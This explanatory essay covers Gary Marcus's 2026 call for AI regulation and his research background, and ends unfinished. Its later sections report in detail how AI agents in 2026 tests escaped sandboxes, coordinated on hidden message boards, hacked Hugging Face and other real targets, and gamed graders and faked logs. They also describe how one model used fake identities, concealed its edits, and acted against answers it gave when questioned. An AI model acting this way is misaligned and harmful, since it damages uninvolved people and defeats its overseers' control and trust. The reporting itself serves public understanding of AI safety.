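# Gary Marcus's October 2026 warning that reckless AI could cause deaths, and the case for regulation

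## What Gary Marcus said on Fox Business in October 2026

On 5 October 2026, the American television channel Fox Business published a report on an interview with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code). Marcus warned that AI could cause deaths. He called for more regulation, arguing that neither the industry's own safety rules nor the White House's measures were enough. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

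Nora Moriarty's report, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), drew on Marcus's appearance on The Claman Countdown, Fox Business's afternoon stock market program. Fox Business published the report online at 2:54 pm Eastern time on a Monday. The show leads up to the 4 pm closing bell, so the interview probably aired on Friday 2 October or earlier, unless the channel wrote it up before airing it.

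Marcus was speaking to investors, on a show where other guests had taken the opposite side. That summer Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, had warned there against European-style AI rules, saying Europe had "regulated itself out of business", according to the list of clips in Fox Business' *Semiconductor stocks soar as strong Microsoft outlook revives AI trade*.

In its headline, Fox Business paired the warning about deaths with the call for more regulation. In a summary beneath it, the channel added that Marcus considers self-regulation and "White House safety frameworks" insufficient. In a second summary, for social media, it said he believes the White House's "self-policing approach" leaves infrastructure vulnerable. Fox Business quoted only one word from Marcus, "reckless", and paraphrased the rest.

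A person is reckless, rather than merely careless, when they know of a danger and go ahead anyway. In other statements from those weeks, Marcus made that charge against companies rather than the technology. On 31 August, in an interview with PBS News, he told Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that he was most alarmed by how little OpenAI had watched its agents, and he spoke of "an arrogance that we're seeing from Silicon Valley". Nine days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the leading laboratories were "knowingly and by their own admission" doing something incredibly dangerous without the public's consent.

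The point about infrastructure suggests how AI could cause deaths. Hospitals, power grids and water systems run on computers. If an agent breaks into those computers, on its own or at someone's direction, people who depend on these services can die. Marcus had given PBS News a reason to expect such break-ins when he said that developers cannot simply tell an agent not to steal passwords or harm people, because it does not understand what the instruction means. Later in October, he wrote "Who knows what piece of infrastructure might be attacked next" under a post about American banks in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*.

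The White House's newest measure was the accord, a voluntary safety commitment that companies had signed there on 29 September. That evening Marcus said on television that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). He had made a similar objection in June, when President Trump issued an executive order on AI. In a newsletter post that Sawyer (2026) circulated as *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus complained that the order's testing of models before release was voluntary and focused mainly on cybersecurity. "Companies can choose to ignore it," he wrote. He also called the order "genuinely a step in the right direction", so his complaint was that it was too weak and too narrow.

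Marcus is professor emeritus at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and Robust.AI, according to his publisher's page, *Gary Marcus* (Penguin Random House). His books include the best seller *Guitar Zero*, *Rebooting AI*, which he wrote with Ernest Davis, and *Taming Silicon Valley*, on the power of technology companies. When he testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he introduced himself as "someone who genuinely loves AI", in remarks that TIME published as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*. He is known, though, for his doubts about AI. In August 2025, Lichtenberg's *'It's almost tragic'* presented the backlash against AI as confirmation of what Marcus had been arguing for years.

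### "Could" and "will"

Fox Business wrote in its headline that AI "could" lead to deaths, but in both summaries it wrote that AI "will" lead to them. These claims need different evidence.

To show that AI could kill people, Marcus needs to describe a believable way it could cause a death. A year without deaths does not refute that claim. Saying that AI will kill people is a forecast, and supporting it also requires showing that deaths are likely to happen that way. A forecast without a date is hard to test, since its defender can always say that the deaths are still to come.

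The weaker claim may be enough for policy. People don't wait for proof that a car with bad brakes will hit someone before taking it off the road. Marcus made this comparison a few days after the Fox report in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), arguing that companies should withdraw agents "just like a car with defective brakes".

Marcus's own published words mostly support "could" rather than "will". He wrote about risk in his boycott post of 9 September, which said that the laboratories "are already causing harm, and things could conceivably get much worse", and in the subtitle of his October post on a recall, "Every minute we wait risks disaster". He has made firmer predictions about lesser harms. He told senators in 2023 that the new systems "can and will create persuasive lies", and he told PBS News that if companies just let agents loose,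 "some bad things are going to happen". He does not predict deaths in any of these statements. He may well have said "will" on air, since Fox Business used the word twice, but it did so in paraphrase, and "could" is the safer reading of his position.

The two claims move closer together when a small risk is repeated often enough to become a near certainty. Suppose that each run of an AI agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, and that the runs were independent of one another. The chance of at least one death in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 63 percent after a million runs and over 99 percent after five million. Marcus made the general point on PBS News, saying that the more agents a company has hacking away at things, "the more risk that you run". These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on the assumed chance per run. If that chance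 were one in a trillion, the chance of a death would still be very small after five million runs.

With either verb, the warning is about some people dying in accidents or attacks. Marcus rejects the idea that AI is about to kill everyone, and said so at length on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

### The terms of the argument

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A phone keyboard that offers "you" after "thank" does something similar on a tiny scale. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Marcus said the models are "just doing autocomplete", which is "surprisingly handy, but it's also unreliable". His example was a system that wrote that Elon Musk had died in a car accident in March 2018. The sentence is plausible as text, and prediction alone includes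 no step that checks it against the daily evidence that Musk is alive.

In August 2026, Marcus told PBS News that language models were still the core technology but "no longer the only one". He said developers had added loops that make a system try again until it gets a task right, and he agreed that the systems were becoming more powerful.

An AI agent is a model that receives a goal and tools, such as internet access, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot asked about a trip to Rome lists some flights, but an agent can open the airline's website, compare the fares and pay with the customer's card. The customer may catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent will have already bought the ticket. Developers are therefore supposed to test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment without internet access, and monitor what they do there.

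Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models. A bank that uses one of their models to run its help desk is not a frontier developer.

The main proposals for keeping these companies careful are self-regulation, regulation and liability. If a restaurant kitchen were self-regulated, the owner would write the hygiene rules, check the kitchen and face no legal penalty for ignoring the results. Under regulation, the city would write the rules and send an inspector who could close the restaurant. Liability would apply after a customer fell ill and sued, and a judge could then make the owner pay for the harm.

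David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, argued for self-regulation in September. CBS News based the title *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* on his position. Sacks thought fears of AI harming people were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Marcus wants both regulation and liability. His model for regulation is finance, where, he said on PBS News, "You must follow best practices, or you're in violation." For AI, those practices would include monitoring agents and making sure sandboxes work. The list would have to change with the technology, since a fixed rule written for chatbots would have been of little use against agents.

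In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus complained that AI companies expect the public to absorb the damage from their products "without them paying a nickel", as Hendrix quoted him in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024). By August 2026 he was asking for criminal liability, which means prosecution as well as compensation.

Some opponents of regulation want liability to replace it. Marcus answered them on 17 September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but thought that the attack on regulation "simply doesn't follow". He called liability "pointless" without rules suited to AI. This overstates the case, because a company that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to be careful even without inspections. But his argument is strongest when the harm is a death, because compensation comes too late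 for the person who died and only a rule that applies beforehand can require precautions.

### Two claims to test

Marcus made a factual claim, that AI could cause people's deaths, and a political one, that governments should impose binding safety rules on AI companies. The relevant evidence for the factual claim is the record of deaths so far, the behavior of agents in tests and real incidents, and the state of the defenses around hospitals and power grids. The political claim depends on whether companies keep their voluntary promises, whether binding rules would have prevented the harms in question, and what drawbacks such rules would have.

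Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. On the day of the accord, Trump argued that the United States must not lose its lead over China, and someone who shares that worry might agree that AI is dangerous but still oppose regulation. Someone else might expect no deaths but still want strict rules against fraud.

Marcus's case for regulation assumes that the danger comes largely from careless companies. Rules that force OpenAI to monitor its agents would remove much of the risk if he is right. But if agents also escape from careful companies, good practice will not be enough, and the case for keeping the product off the market becomes stronger. Marcus moved toward that position within a week of the Fox report, when news of an incident at Anthropic led him to call for the recall.

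## How Marcus came to call for regulation, 1998 to 2025

Marcus spent about thirty years studying how children and machines learn before he took up law and policy. He told Hendrix in 2024 that he wrote his doctoral dissertation with the psychologist Steven Pinker on why children learning English say "goed" instead of "went". The dissertation also dealt with neural networks, programs in which many simple connected units learn from examples. Some psychologists thought such networks could explain how children learn the past tense. Marcus doubted it, and his later distrust of AI products grew out of that doubt.

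### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Suppose that someone shows you the four training pairs below and asks what goes with 1111.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, a typical person | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, the network | 1111 | 1110 |

Nearly everyone answers 1111, because the rule seems to be "copy the number". But every training number ends in 0, so the rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fits the examples just as well, and it gives 1110. Binary numbers that end in 0 are even, so the puzzle tests whether a learner who has seen only even numbers will copy an odd one.

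This four-digit version comes from *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He had first run the experiment with ten digits, in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). His network had ten input units, ten output units and a middle layer of ten. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it copied them correctly. When he trained it only on the even ones, it failed on the odd ones, ending them with a 0. It still failed when he changed the learning rate or the order of examples, or added more units or layers.

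The explanation lies in the training method, back-propagation, which compares each output with the correct answer and then adjusts the strength, or weight, of every connection. For a connection from a unit *a* to an output unit *j*, the adjustment is

change in weight = learning rate × (target of *j* − output of *j*) × output of *j* × (1 − output of *j*) × activity of *a*

The input unit for the last digit is always off during training, so its activity is 0. The formula for adjusting its connections multiplies by that activity, so they stay at their random starting values. The output unit for the last digit has a target of 0 in every example, so each adjustment pushes it toward 0. The formula for each output unit uses no other output unit's target or output. The network therefore has to learn each column separately, and learning to copy the other digits does not help it copy the last one.

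Marcus called the network's answer a "perfectly reasonable induction", since a final 1 had a probability of zero in the training data. But people generalize differently, he argued, so a network of this kind cannot fully explain the human mind. He found the same gap with words when he trained another type of network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose". Given "a blicket is a", it failed to produce "blicket". He argued that training on 999 words would not help the network with the thousandth. Yet seven-month-old babies who had listened for two minutes to patterns like "ga na ga" paid more attention to sequences of entirely new syllables when they broke the pattern than when they followed it.

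Jeff Elman, the cognitive scientist who had designed the network in the word test, accepted the result but thought it harmless. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he compared it to an experiment on cats. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, but nobody concludes that cats cannot learn. He added that babies come to the laboratory with a great deal of earlier experience, while a network has only what the experimenter gives it. Elman also trained a network on sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. After enough training, it predicted "boy" as a possible ending for "the girl talks to", because "boy" was otherwise used like other words for people. Marcus replied in the 2001 chapter that this was an easier task, because Elman's network only had to place "boy" in a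 familiar category, while copying requires a new output for every new input.

Elman's point about experience is stronger now than it was in 1998, because large language models are trained on so much text that few of their inputs contain an element wholly absent from training. These models also reuse the same weights at every position in a text, which Marcus's small network did not. Marcus himself had not ruled out other designs. In the 2001 chapter he showed that a network with a single unit for the whole number can copy any number it receives. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that today's models must fail.

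Marcus drew a broader claim from it, that networks are good at filling in between their examples and poor at going beyond them. Engineers call the second problem distribution shift. In June 2025, he wrote in an article in Communications of the ACM that the generalizations of neural networks "tend to break down" outside the data they trained on. This claim is weaker than the "cannot" of 1998, and it rests on tests of current models rather than on the mathematics of one training method.

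The test he was discussing came from researchers at Apple, who gave models increasingly difficult puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the puzzle can be made so long that a model reaches the limit on the length of its answer before it can finish. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Running out of space on move 20,000 does not show that a model cannot reason.

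Marcus also told Hendrix that *The Algebraic Mind* had predicted hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. His favorite example is a chatbot's statement that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He explained that a model breaks its training text into small pieces and rebuilds them into probable combinations, without keeping track of where the pieces came from. This fault differs from the one in the copying experiment, because the training data does include chickens and pets. But the result is similar for the user, since the sentence about Henrietta and the number 1110 both have the right form and nothing about them shows that they are wrong.

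This technical complaint became a safety complaint when companies began to rely on instructions to control how their products behave. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus argued that if a model learns patterns rather than rules, nobody can rely on it to obey instructions like "Don't lie" or "don't hallucinate." He made the same argument about agents and stolen passwords in August 2026.

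### From ChatGPT to the Senate

Until late 2022, Marcus mostly wrote about science and thought well of the technology industry. He told Hendrix that this changed after ChatGPT, more because of how companies reacted to its success than because of the program itself. He compared Microsoft's handling of two chatbots. In 2016 the company withdrew Tay within about twelve hours of its release, after it began repeating Nazi slogans. In 2023 its new chatbot, known as Sydney, told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should get a divorce. Microsoft patched Sydney and kept it available. Marcus concluded that the prospect of large profits had made the company less cautious. Tay's failure was worse and harder to fix, but he was comparing the same company under different commercial pressure.

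In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The next month, in his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), he called for a global nonprofit to regulate AI.

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. "We have built machines that are like bulls in a china shop", Marcus told the senators, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". Fox Business's headline used "reckless" more than three years later, though in 2023 Marcus applied the word to the machines rather than the companies.

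He spoke mainly about political lies, market manipulation and false accusations, but also mentioned a suicide to which a chatbot seemed to have contributed. He also gave a warning about security that reads differently after the summer of 2026. Programmers had just used OpenAI's models to build AutoGPT, an early agent that could go online and write its own code, and Marcus warned that this might have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences".

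### What he asked for in 2023

Marcus sketched his proposals at the hearing and set them out more fully a month later in his written answers to senators' questions, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023).

**A national AI agency** would follow the technology as it changed, coordinate the agencies that already dealt with parts of it, and look for harms that no existing law covered. Marcus suggested starting from the organization chart of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A commissioner would run the agency, with directors below who might each take a type of AI, such as driverless cars, or a type of risk, such as cybercrime.

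Before offering a system to the public on a large scale, a company would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or safeguards. The regulator would weigh risks against benefits, as drug regulators do. A small release for research would need little more than registration.

After a system's release, auditors would keep checking it for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. Companies would need licenses and would have to watermark their systems' output, adding a hidden mark that identifies its source. An injured person could then trace the harm to a company, which would be legally liable even for indirect harm, such as a flood of false stories that someone else produced with its tools.

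An international agency would coordinate countries' policies so that a company would not face a separate set of rules in each country.

Marcus imagined a neutral international body for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. It would do research rather than enforce rules, and might develop safer kinds of AI that private companies had little reason to fund.

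He also asked for public research money, disclosure of training data, and access for independent scientists. He went further than most of his allies on copyright. He proposed that companies should need permission to train on protected work, and that systems that could not identify and pay their sources should lose legal access to it after perhaps three years.

The comparison with medicines is partly persuasive. Both drug makers and AI companies know more about their products than customers do, and both profit from selling early. But a drug treats a particular disease, so a trial can measure whether patients recover. People use the same chatbot for help with homework, contracts and medical symptoms, and the company may change it next month. A safety case for such a product would have to specify which uses it covers, and Marcus did not explain how it would do so.

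His scheme also put the strictest check at release. The agents in the July 2026 break-in escaped from a test, so a review at release would have come too late. The monitoring and sandbox rules he wanted by August 2026 would apply before release.

Senator Josh Hawley argued for lawsuits at the hearing. In his written answers, Marcus agreed with Altman that the country needed a new liability framework.

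### Taming Silicon Valley

By the time Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley* in September 2024, Congress had passed none of this. He told Hendrix that he had tried to keep his list of demands as short as possible but still had about eleven. They included privacy, payment for artists and writers, openness about training data, testing before wide release, independent oversight, and liability. He wanted the government to fund other approaches to AI and to use taxes to reward products that benefit society. He meant some of these measures to change the science as well as limit the damage, because he believed the industry was spending almost all its money on one flawed method.

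If Congress could do only one thing, Marcus wanted it to create the agency. He argued that senators could not write laws fast enough to keep up with each new model, and he recalled Senator Dick Durbin agreeing at the hearing. Senators should no more be expected to evaluate a language model, he said, than to read the trial data for a weight-loss drug. Existing agencies were doing their best with powers that Congress had designed for other things. Defamation law, for instance, often depends on what the speaker intended, and a chatbot has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

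Yet he did not expect Congress to act soon, because a new agency would take territory from existing ones, and setting up the Department of Homeland Security had been painful. The European Union had passed a law on AI, but Americans, he said, were "sitting ducks". He instead proposed that the public boycott generative AI until companies respected copyright and dealt with discrimination. He thought the companies would have to improve if everyone stopped using it for six months, but admitted that he was unlikely to persuade enough people. In September 2026 he called for a boycott again, this time mainly over security.

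### Can AI be both stupid and dangerous?

In the same conversation with Hendrix, Marcus made fun of a chatbot that failed a puzzle about getting a man and a woman across a river in a boat. Its plan had the man row over, leave the boat, swim back and somehow recover the boat before fetching the woman. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter saw at once that they could cross together. A reader might fairly ask how a program that fails this puzzle can threaten elections, let alone lives, since Marcus seems to argue both that AI is too stupid to be useful and that it is too powerful to leave alone.

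Marcus would answer that an unintelligent system can be dangerous because its mistakes do the damage, and the powers people give it determine how much. A program that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times is a nuisance when it recommends films. If a hospital lets the same program set drug doses without a check, it will eventually harm a patient.

The objection is even weaker for criminals, who can tolerate failure rates that an employer would not accept. If a fraudster uses AI to send a million messages and only one in a thousand works, there are still a thousand victims. Marcus made a version of this point to Hendrix when he said that chatbots lend themselves to misinformation and online fraud because they are so bad at sticking to facts.

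But unreliability alone cannot explain the break-in of July 2026, because an agent has to be good at hacking to get into a well-defended system. The objection is right about that. AI systems are uneven, so an agent can be highly skilled at finding weaknesses in software and still fail to respect the limits of its task. This fits Marcus's complaint that developers cannot count on models to follow a rule, but he also has to admit how skilled the models have become. Progress can also make accidents rarer but more harmful, since models may get better at hacking as they get better at following instructions.

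### Marcus's record as a forecaster

Unlike most commentators, Marcus has made many dated predictions, and he publishes his own scores. In March 2024 he posted seven forecasts for that year: several models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance, price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust cure for hallucinations, only modest business adoption, and only modest profits. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024. For 2025, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct.

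Some evidence supports these scores. Hallucinations persisted, and Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* supports the prediction that agents would disappoint that year. It describes an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. But Marcus was scoring his own predictions, and words like "modest" gave him plenty of leeway. Several of the predictions also said that something extraordinary would not happen within a year, and forecasts like that usually come true.

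They were still worth making, because prominent people were saying the opposite. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it but got no reply, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). In August 2026, Musk made a similar forecast for the end of 2027. Marcus has predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, will not arrive by then.

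His financial forecasts have also done fairly well. He had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a commercial "dud", and in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) he pointed to falling prices, strong competition and scarce profits, all of which he had predicted when OpenAI looked far ahead of everyone else. But a useful product can still make little money, so scarce profits do not show that the technology is a dud.

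He did worst on reasoning. In 2022 he wrote an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and in 2024 he told Hendrix that the best models could not reason nearly as well as his daughter. The qualification about o3 turned out to matter more than the seven successes. o3 belonged to a new line of systems that work through a problem at length before they answer, and these systems went on to transform mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the results of 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds more solutions.

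Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library confirmed that the proof is correct, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

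Hardly anyone expected this. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that just a week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. In July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has devoted much of his career to Lean, had told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Informed people had shared Marcus's doubts, but he had been much more insistent than most of them.

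When the Erdős result came out in May, Marcus called it "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he called the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it changed little, because Alpöge had guided the models for months and they had relied on Lean and on a library of two million lines that people had built over years. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was of little use for anything else. He added that he had predicted in 2024 that AI would improve most where a computer can check the answers.

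His last point is his best. He had also recommended for years combining neural networks with symbolic systems such as Lean. But Lean is mainly a checker. It can reject bad steps and fill in some routine ones, but Alpöge and the language models, which Marcus had said were poor at formal reasoning, did the long search for good steps. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Anthropic's models also write software and answer ordinary questions. His theory may also have become impossible to disprove, since he can attribute a network's failures to the limits of networks and any success with a tool to the value of hybrids.

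His prediction about checkable answers also applies to hacking, where an attempt to enter a computer either works or fails, but he did not draw out this implication for safety in that post. Someone who expected AI to advance rapidly in mathematics for this reason should have expected the same in cybersecurity, where models made large gains in tests during 2026. His 2023 warning about AutoGPT was right about where the technology was heading, although his general message, that it was running out of steam, suggested otherwise.

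### Does the case for regulation depend on the forecasts?

Most of Marcus's case for regulation does not depend on his prediction that AI progress will stall. He wants rules because companies release systems that they cannot fully control and leave other people to suffer the harm. This can happen with a weak system that has too much access or with a very strong one. If progress stalls, society will have to live with unreliable products for a long time, and if it continues, products will be able to do more damage when they fail. A government therefore has a reason to want monitoring and outside checks even if it is unsure which will happen.

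The forecasts matter more for judging the rules' downsides. Marcus told Hendrix in 2024 that he did not use generative AI and was fine without it, and he asked how many people really needed a chatbot. To someone who believes that, a year's delay sacrifices almost nothing, and a strict review or a boycott is an easy choice. But if the same technology can solve the great problems of mathematics, and may do something comparable for medicine, a year's delay could mean losing treatments as well as avoiding accidents. Marcus did say that a regulator should weigh benefits against risks, but his record suggests that he would underestimate the benefits, so his forecasts are a poor guide to how strict the review should be.

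## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies or people during security tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. Marcus's interview with PBS News on 31 August was about the largest of the incidents, a break-in at the company Hugging Face.

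### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what its models were capable of. Most of the trouble came from a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

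OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service that had an internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note on the service for other agents on 12 May, and two weeks later an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, agents overloaded the service and crashed it. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know that agents were using the service as a message board. They had it rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

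By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, then spread through its systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its agents until 20 July, after an alert about strange activity on its own network. By then the agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

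OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in quickly.

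The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Those 198 tasks, 22 percent of the test, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without hacking anything. But they concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader and secondarily to find answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the grader's check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not improve their scores.

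Investigators know about these motives from the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but dropped its objection when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Others gave up their chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

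PBS correctly reported that some agents had tried to delete records of what they did, but this sounds more like a cover-up than it was. METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the ones it noticed were small trials, and in the cases it read, they were meant to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

Much remains uncertain. OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had so much text to read that they gave most of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of it went to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not know why a large share of the attacking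 agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack lost its main coordinators then, so its decline is weak evidence of how far the agents would have gone.

### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

Other companies besides OpenAI also reported incidents. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, and Meta had reported something similar by the end of August, as Brangham and Norris mentioned when introducing Marcus.

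Anthropic's incidents occurred during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

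The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had opened the internet connection on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August explains that its testers gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do for a capable attacker. The testers did not tell the models to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

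In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led Mythos 5 to conclude that it could not finish the task without going outside the exercise. But in others, it went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

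A more sympathetic explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the simulation. It had written as much, and had called the people it targeted "personas". UK AISI tested this explanation and announced the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), gives the details.

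The researchers replayed the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work and then continues from the summary. They edited this summary to include up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue, while another program simulated the internet's responses so that nothing could reach anyone outside.

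With about four edits in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked when it went back to work. With all sixteen edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. After the researchers added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model held back in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

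The replays make an honest mistake unlikely, but their weakness is that they really were simulations, so a model that said so was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. But that weakness doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 gave one answer when questioned and acted on another. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were also poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might well keep. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and actions in five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although for some of them it depended on the question's wording. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected more often that it was being tested.

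Anthropic's reaction hardened over these months. In its first statement on the British test, it called for "a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It then paused some outside tests and tightened its monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. On the day of the British report, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quoted that phrase in its summary.

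### Rogue agents or badly controlled software?

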